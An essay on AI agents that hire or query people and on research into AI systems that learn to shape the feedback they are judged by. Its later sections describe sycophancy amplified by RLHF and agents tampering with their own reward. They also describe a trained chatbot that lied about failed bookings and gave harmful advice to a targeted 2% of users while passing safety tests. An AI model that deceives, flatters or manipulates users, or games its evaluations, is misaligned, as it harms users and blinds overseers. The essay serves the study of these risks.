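Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself on the site for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened when he then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. He could still refuse, but an agent that can keep asking indefinitely can make refusing much more trouble. Another client promised 50 cents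 for each flyer he put up, changed the meeting place while he was in a taxi and then didn't have the flyers ready.

Rogers earned nothing in two days, and every task he tried turned out to be advertising for AI startups. This was only one short test, but it fits the other accounts. One of the February study's two authors followed an Instagram page for a listing and submitted proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. In October, Parolari wrote that some users had received hardly any offers or had struggled to get their money.

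The company is much more optimistic. It told Y Combinator that AI will create demand for "more human work, not less", and that its mission is to create jobs and coordinate workers around the world. Liteplo says the jobs are basic for now because the company is focusing on tasks anyone can do, although clients also post skilled work such as photography and software testing.

A reasonable argument supports the company's view. If an agent can find someone in a distant city within minutes, it may create new work from errands that were never worth arranging, such as checking whether a shop has put a product on display. But the reported revenue is small so far. Liteplo reports 500,000 users and recurring revenue of $20,000 a month after the first two weeks, or four cents per user, and this is the company's revenue, not workers' earnings. About half of the jobs that YeckehZaare examined didn't require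 a physical presence, and agents may learn to do some of those themselves. A paid task also isn't new work if the client would otherwise have hired someone another way. The Budapest sign probably was new work, but only because an artist was curious about the site itself.

### Shops with an AI manager

A few people now have regular jobs under an AI manager. Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI systems behave when they run businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, gave Luna $100,000, a debit card and one instruction, to build a profitable business, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had advertised the jobs,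 interviewed the applicants and hired staff. It also reported early mistakes in scheduling and ordering.

Luna doesn't always need people as sensors. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, it found painters on Yelp to get the shop ready, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review based on its own visual inspection. It also controls the shop's security cameras. Luna used the painters as actuators and could check their work itself. Kaia Rivera, one of the employees, is both an actuator and a sensor. She unlocks the door and stocks the shelves, and she also watches for shoplifters.

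Rivera calls Luna the most lenient boss she has had. The agent approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and reassured staff after 27 late arrivals. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and often messaged staff late at night and at weekends. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder first.

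"I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," Rivera told The New York Times. She therefore has more influence over the business than a RentAHuman worker has over a task. But part of that influence comes from Luna's bad memory, and Rivera could lose that part if Andon Labs installed a more reliable manager.

Andon Labs formally employs the staff who work for the AI agent Luna and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the company has had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

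The founders gave Luna the goal of making a profit. In Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, Backlund says they also want to understand how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common. The shop's employees are therefore also taking part in an experiment, and the company's researchers evaluate their messages with Luna.

Making a profit and treating staff kindly may conflict. In its first five months the shop took in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs paid Anthropic for the AI that ran it. Petersson welcomes Luna's kindness to the staff, but etailment reports that he also pointed to tests in which more ruthless models were more profitable. An owner who cared only about profit would have a reason to choose a more ruthless model.

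Andon Labs also set the goal for a second business, a café in Stockholm. It leased the café, gave an agent named Mona a budget and told it to run the place, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Petersson describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers. That is true of the hiring, but Andon Labs decided to open the café.

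### Filming chores for robots

RentAHuman also pays people to record household chores so that developers can use the recordings to train robots. The company lists this among the uses it has already handled, and its front page offers clients a way to "collect human data on autopilot". An agent may find the workers and gather the files, but the AI and robotics companies that buy the recordings set the goal. RentAHuman set the goal itself when it tried out an AI-managed laundromat to study how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures.

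Someone hired to film her own chores is an unusual sensor because she mostly records herself. If the listing is honest, she knows what the recording is for and can turn the job down. Other people in her home may appear in it without agreeing to be filmed.

The work is also in tension with the company's promise of more jobs. Workers are helping to train robots, and if the training succeeds, the robots will do some of the physical tasks that agents now have to hire people to do. But the market could still grow if Bhatt's forecast about the observation gap is right.

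## What repeated queries do to people

An agent that gets a quick, useful answer from someone is likely to ask them again. Bhatt predicts that people who are asked repeatedly will start approving requests without reading them, that constant small checks will erode their professional judgement, and that whoever answers fastest will get the most requests. Good evidence supports the first prediction. The evidence on skill and judgement is mixed, and most of it concerns people who were getting help from AI. Hardly any evidence exists on who gets the most requests.

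### Approving without reading

Bhatt imagines a content moderator whose AI agent flags so many posts that she defaults to "approve" or stops reading. The agent treats her clicks as information and becomes confidently wrong. Coding agents are a good way to test this prediction, because they constantly ask for permission and their makers can count the replies.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more telling. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt may show only a line of code.

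Anthropic also ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, showed them one prompt containing a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only 6 that it missed.

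Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they had much time to tire.

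Reports from real use are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, commands ran on automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often approval works.

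People who switch off approval prompts may still be overseeing the agent. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps at which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form with experience, but it also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

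Researchers who interviewed or observed users are more cautious about what an approval means. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some systems use past approvals to decide what to permit in future, so an approval given out of fatigue could become a standing permission.

Reviewers can also fail while trying hard. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Fewer prompts would help a moderator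 who has stopped reading, but not someone who reads everything and checks the wrong thing.

### Rare problems and wandering minds

Psychologists were studying a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners look for things that are rarely there, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. In a simulated baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Training doesn't seem to prevent this, since professionals show much the same pattern as novices.

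Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Let H be the share of real targets that a person reports and F the share of harmless items that they wrongly report, and let z convert each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless items. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence they want before they object. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, which gives d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. If her criterion rises to 0.9 while her sensitivity stays the same, she catches only 65% of the dangerous commands and wrongly refuses about 1.5% of the safe ones. The agent's owner may even think she has improved, because she now refuses far fewer safe commands.

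Caruso and colleagues attribute most of the effect of rarity to this kind of shift in the criterion. They also describe experiments in which people shifted more when told after each search whether they were right, because people learn to expect nothing after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers. Users may likewise learn to expect no problems when an agent carries on without incident after each approval, though nobody in these experiments was supervising an agent.

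Boredom may matter more than researchers had assumed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, they said whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in most of the analyses. The measure relies on people noticing and admitting that their attention had drifted, and most jobs are less dull than this task.

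How far this applies to a human sensor depends on what the agent asks for. In one of Bhatt's examples, a climate-risk agent asks a resident near a bridge to photograph the water level. Her photo will show any flood even if she is daydreaming when she takes it. If the agent instead asks her every morning whether the river looks unusually high, she is in the same position as the baggage screener.

### Do constant checks erode skill?

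Bhatt writes that a person who constantly makes small checks "gets better at confirming but worse at reasoning". The closest test of this comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen and the doctor decides whether each one is real.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that caused alarm. Four centres in Poland introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it in some procedures but not others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The sample was 1,443 procedures by 19 very experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).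 After adjustment for differences between patients, exposure to AI was associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed between the periods. The later group of patients included more men and more people under sedation, and Zhou thinks the adjustment probably missed other differences. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI only in this study.

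A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

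| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Adjusted or estimated odds after removal, relative to before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. After it was removed, they showed no clear lasting benefit and no loss of skill, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

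The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval includes a fall in the odds of up to 24%, and the Polish interval includes a fall as small as 11%, so a moderate loss would fit both. The Polish doctors still had the software for some of their colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's marks, and might have readjusted if they had stopped using it entirely.

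In a randomised experiment on learning, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all of the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The effect was fairly large (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be chance.

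The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to supervise an agent's code. But scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Subgroups that let it write or fix their code averaged 24% to 39%, while those that asked it to explain things averaged 65% to 86%, roughly matching or exceeding the scores of people who worked without AI. Each subgroup had only two to seven members, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

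Larger and longer studies also have mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to elite competitions. Among recent entrants who reached a leading university contest, a shift towards practice with these signs was associated with better performance without AI. But the contest selects people who can perform unaided, so it probably excludes those whom AI had held back. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because usage logs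 record people applying skills they already have and provide little evidence of whether they are gaining new ones.

Except in colonoscopy, the people in these studies were asking AI for help, whereas a human sensor answers an agent's questions, so the effect on skill could be quite different. Bhatt mentions a junior doctor whom a diagnostic agent sends to see whether a patient's legs are swollen. She still examines the patient, and may become very good at spotting swelling if the agent sends her often, but she gets no practice at working out that the legs are worth checking. None of these studies measures whether someone in her position becomes a worse diagnostician.

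### Judgement in real conversations

People can lose a skill without losing control over their lives. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to go where they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish deskilling from situational disempowerment, which it defines as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with those values. By this definition, the junior doctor's loss would count as disempowerment if it left her unable to see what was wrong with her patients or to act on what she cares about.

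Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were working at Anthropic, looked for these patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message.

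| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across their life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

(The last column also includes cases where the potential was only moderate.)

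These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Coding agents, the source of most evidence on approval, are therefore a poor guide to what happens when people ask about their private lives.

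In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

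The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation in isolation, so it misses anyone who regretted a decision later and never mentioned it to Claude. The AI rater came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. These users had gone to the AI for advice, so the rates are not direct evidence about people whom an agent contacts.

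One pattern comes close to the roles of sensor and actuator. Some users asked an AI for the exact wording of romantic messages, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. They sent what the AI wrote and came back for the next step, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They had started this themselves and could stop, but some later said of their messages that "it wasn't me". The people who received the messages had not chosen to deal with an AI.

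### The mother who answers her phone

Bhatt's best example of a burden on bystanders is an agent that calls a mother for her son's Social Security number because it has learned from his messages that she answers faster than he does. According to Bhatt, the agent optimises for speed and chooses her without regard to her consent.

When an AI agent calls a woman to ask for her son's Social Security number, the call might take two minutes, but the lost time is the least of the harm to her. Her answer improves the agent's record of what she knows and how readily she responds, so she becomes an even better person to call next time. Anyone who breaks into the agent gets that record too, along with a plausible way to approach her. The call is also very hard to tell from fraud. If such calls become normal, she loses the simple rule of never giving the number out over the phone, which protects her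 better than trying to judge each caller.

Families share this kind of information, and she might have been happy to help if her son had called. But calling takes his own time, which limits how often he does it, and she can ask him why he needs the number or tell him to find it himself. When an agent makes the call, he spends almost no time and may not even know about it.

The same limit disappears when the people being asked are strangers. Hardly anyone would phone 80 restaurants themselves to ask about ingredients, as one user's agent reportedly did. If each call took two minutes, the restaurants' staff spent a total of 2 hours and 40 minutes on one person's question. If 200 people in the same city had their agents call the same restaurants in one month, each restaurant would spend almost seven hours on two-minute calls.

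The load on any one person is a simple sum. If agent i sends q(i) queries a day, a share s(i, j) of them goes to person j, and each takes t minutes, then

daily load on person j = t × Σ q(i) s(i, j)

Suppose 30 agents in a hospital each send four one-minute queries a day to a team of six nurses. If the queries are spread evenly, they take 20 minutes of each nurse's day. But if every agent picks whoever usually answers first, one nurse gets all 120 queries, or one every four minutes of an eight-hour shift. Each agent's record would show only four minutes of human time, and limiting each agent to five queries a day wouldn't prevent the overload.

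Bhatt calls this a tax on responsiveness. He has no measurements of it, and it depends on agents choosing people by speed, which may not be common yet. The effect also limits itself, because as the queries pile up, the nurse answers more slowly and the agents start to turn to her colleagues. By then, she has lost the spare time that let her answer quickly. She could ignore her messages for a while, but then a colleague with an urgent question about a patient would also have to wait.

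## When a system learns to shape the reports it depends on

An agent's queries can also change the answers it gets. This matters most when developers train the agent on people's reports, because training reinforces whatever led to favorable reports, whether or not what people reported on improved.

Suppose the agent that asks Bhatt's resident near the bridge about the river also operates a floodgate upstream, and its developers score it by how often she reports no danger. The score comes at the end of a chain that starts with the river's height. The resident sees some of the river, forms a belief about the risk, and sends a report, which becomes a number.

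The agent can raise that number by opening the floodgate in time, which improves the world. It can also select the evidence, by asking her only when the water is low or by switching to a neighbour who worries less. Or it can change her, by telling her every day that high water is normal for the season until she stops mentioning it. All of these produce the same reassuring reports, so training on the reports alone doesn't favour opening the floodgate. The agent doesn't need to plan to deceive her. If it happens to try several ways of asking and some get calmer answers, training will make those more common.

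*Feedback tampering* means raising the approval a person reports without improving what the approval was meant to measure. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, to mean influencing the users who train a reward model, a program that learns to predict people's ratings and then grades the system in their place.

### An answer worth 2 that gets an 8

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should open a bakery. An honest answer, that the rent is too high, is worth 6 points to her, and she rates it 6. A flattering answer is worth only 2, because it nudges her towards a bad lease, but she enjoys it and rates it 8. A system trained on her ratings learns to flatter her, which raises its score by 2 points but makes its answer worth 4 points less to her.

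How much it flatters depends on how hard the training pushes, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training chatbots against a reward model. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what users believe even when they are wrong. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

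starting probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. If the chatbot flatters 10% of the time at the start and the reward model predicts her ratings perfectly, the bakery example works out as follows.

| Strength of training (β) | Flattering answers | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 45% | 6.9 | 4.2 |
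| 2 | 86% | 7.7 | 2.6 |

A developer who looks only at the ratings sees steady progress. The same thing can happen without further training if the developer has the model write several drafts and sends the user the one with the highest predicted rating. With ten drafts, the user gets flattery 65% of the time.

Light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a mistaken user get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. With heavy training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase it. But if the model almost never flatters users at the start, there is little sycophancy for training to amplify.

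Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from rising. In the bakery example, this change takes 2 points off the flattering answer, so that both answers earn 6 and the share of flattery stays at 10%. The penalty doesn't remove the existing flattery. It also requires a way to detect when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong, which for a bakery lease may be about as hard as giving good advice.

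### The delusion box

In the extreme case, a system writes its own reports. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it. They consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The agent that maximises reward uses the box to set its reward signal to the maximum. The agent with a fixed goal feeds itself observations in which it has achieved the goal, and the agent that tries to predict its inputs feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because the box can't teach it anything about the outside world.

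For the reward-maximising agent, they work out when the box becomes irresistible. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since the reward can't exceed 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

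P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work must be 67% sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 must be 91% sure. This agent changes only its reward and can still see everything else. Under certain conditions, it then behaves as if its only task were to survive.

A person can be part of such a box. If an agent can get the resident to report "no danger" whatever the river does, it controls its own input through her. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes an AI that ends up with creatures bred to approve of what it does. But people are harder to control than the imaginary box because they notice things, compare notes and change their minds, and a real system can only exploit the weaknesses that its training or planning happens to find.

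### Removing the reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects the mistake. Two squares reverse the reward when the agent steps on them, one for rocks and one for diamonds. An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses these squares to get rewarded for both objects, then collects them all.

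One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its current reward function will always guide it. This agent neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and it ends up gathering diamonds. However, it can't prepare for changes to its reward function, even predictable ones.

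Another remedy is to reward the agent according to the feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent at the bridge would then try to satisfy the preferences the resident would have had if it had only asked her plain questions, so talking her out of her worries wouldn't raise its score. However, the agent has to estimate reports that nobody made, which can take a lot of computing. It may also ignore a real change of mind that she wouldn't have had under the harmless policy. And because it still benefits from knowing more about what she wants, it might forcefully interrogate her, to use an example from the paper. Systems that treat feedback as evidence of a person's hidden goal have the same problem.

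These results assume that a change in the feedback affects the world only through what the agent then does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and this one is especially doubtful when the feedback comes from people. For example, a resident who has stopped worrying about the river not only reports less concern but also stops warning her neighbours, which affects them regardless of what the agent does.

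### When the system can change what people want

So far, we have assumed that the person has some settled interest that her reports could get wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, how much a person values an action depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob never wants to see it as he is now, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100 because he now enjoys it, so the running total is −100, then 0, then +100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. His later ratings are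 sincere, so checking whether he means them wouldn't reveal the problem.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious flaw.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It converts Bob |
| Satisfaction as judged at the end | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | It holds people to views they would have outgrown |
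| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without it | It can't aim to improve on those preferences |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence allowed | It often does nothing |
| Satisfaction with the next step only | It overlooks later harm |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Whatever every version of the person accepts over having no system | It often does nothing |

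Designers can score actions by the preferences people would have had without the system, so that it gains nothing by changing them. This objective protects Bob, because he would have kept rating the content −100 if he had never seen it. But designers would have to know how his views would have developed on their own. The objective can also lead people into lives they dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, though he later rates that life −10 per step.

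Designers can instead let the system count people's satisfaction and subtract a penalty for any shift in preferences that it causes, as Carroll, Dragan and others proposed for recommender systems in 2022. With a one-off penalty of 1,000 points, converting Bob still gives the system a higher score if it plans at least 13 steps ahead, whereas a penalty of 100 points for every step that he remains changed would protect him however far ahead it plans. This approach also requires an estimate of what Bob would have believed without the system's influence, and it penalises changes that he would be glad of.

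Training on approval of single steps avoids that estimate. The system is rewarded only for how the person judges its next action, so it has no reason to accept Bob's −100 now for his enthusiasm later. But this training also makes the system worse at tasks that need a long plan, and it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust over the following weeks, so a system that looks one step ahead keeps serving it, while one that looks further might stop. The method also relies on people judging each step before they approve it, which is doubtful if they click "approve" as readily as users of coding agents do.

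### Teaching changes people too

Forbidding all influence would rule out teaching and advice, which always change people. A tutor has failed if a pupil ends the year with exactly the beliefs they would have had anyway. When Carroll and colleagues add a strict ban on influence to their model, the only policy it allows in most of their examples is doing nothing.

They also point out that you can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is bad. Suppose Bob dreads a choir rehearsal, goes because a friend insists, and then loves singing. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy example, though most people would think the friend had done him a favour. The last objective in the table is meant to avoid this question by allowing influence only when every version of the person finds the result at least as good as having no system, but it would rule out the influence in the choir example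 as well as in the conspiracy one.

A usable standard therefore has to cover how the change comes about, and the tests for mere use help with this. A pupil knows that the lessons are meant to change him, can usually argue with the teacher, and may have chosen the subject. The resident at the bridge thinks she is reporting on a river and doesn't know that the questions are meant to calm her. Even consent given beforehand doesn't settle everything. In another of Carroll and colleagues' cases, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her some. There may be no general rule for which request to obey, but people regularly get such requests from friends and often handle them acceptably.

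It also helps if the people a system influences don't grade it. Schools do something like this when outside examiners mark the pupils' work, so that a teacher gains little by persuading the class that it has learned a lot. Likewise, an agent could be free to advise the resident as long as its score came from a gauge on the bridge. But if the bridge had a gauge, the agent might not need to ask her at all. Where people are the only sensors, designers could at least compare some of the reports with reports from people the agent has never contacted, though this costs money and takes more people's time.

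### Targeting one user in fifty

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot gave therapy-like support, booked travel, advised users who were considering something harmful, and answered political questions.

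The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded support. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. Users couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to give them false evidence by saying that the booking had gone through. It also learned to influence what they wanted by talking them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

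The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only a minority rewarded harmful advice. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, and it gave them harmful advice while behaving well with everyone else. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. An average over all users would hardly reveal the harm, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

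The remedies the team tried were disappointing. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model replaced its lies with more steering away from the trip, which is harder to detect. When the team let the model reason before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

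All the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made some of them easy to exploit. They also call one of the four settings unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on gameable feedback can produce, but not how often this happens in practice. It is also evidence against relying on approval of single steps. The therapy conversations consisted of a single reply, and training over as many as ten steps didn't make the behaviour much worse, probably because the longer training was unstable.

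### Sycophancy in real chatbots

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

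OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' verdict. OpenAI has not isolated the effect of the ratings, so the case only suggests that they were a cause. It is better evidence that users' approval can't serve as the final check on a system that may have learned to win it.

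Experiments with people support this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people still trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI didn't reduce its influence.

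*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers, counting only *inappropriate agreement*, such as endorsing a false claim. In one collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was justified. When users made invalid moral claims, raters in one collection preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while those in another slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The preference therefore depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what they think they are judging. But even a small bias can grow under strong training, as the bakery example shows.

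Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some instructions rewarded agreement, and one told the grader to favour answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. A small model trained using instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its answers, compared with 36.9% when the instructions played them down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, so the effect of typical instructions might be smaller.

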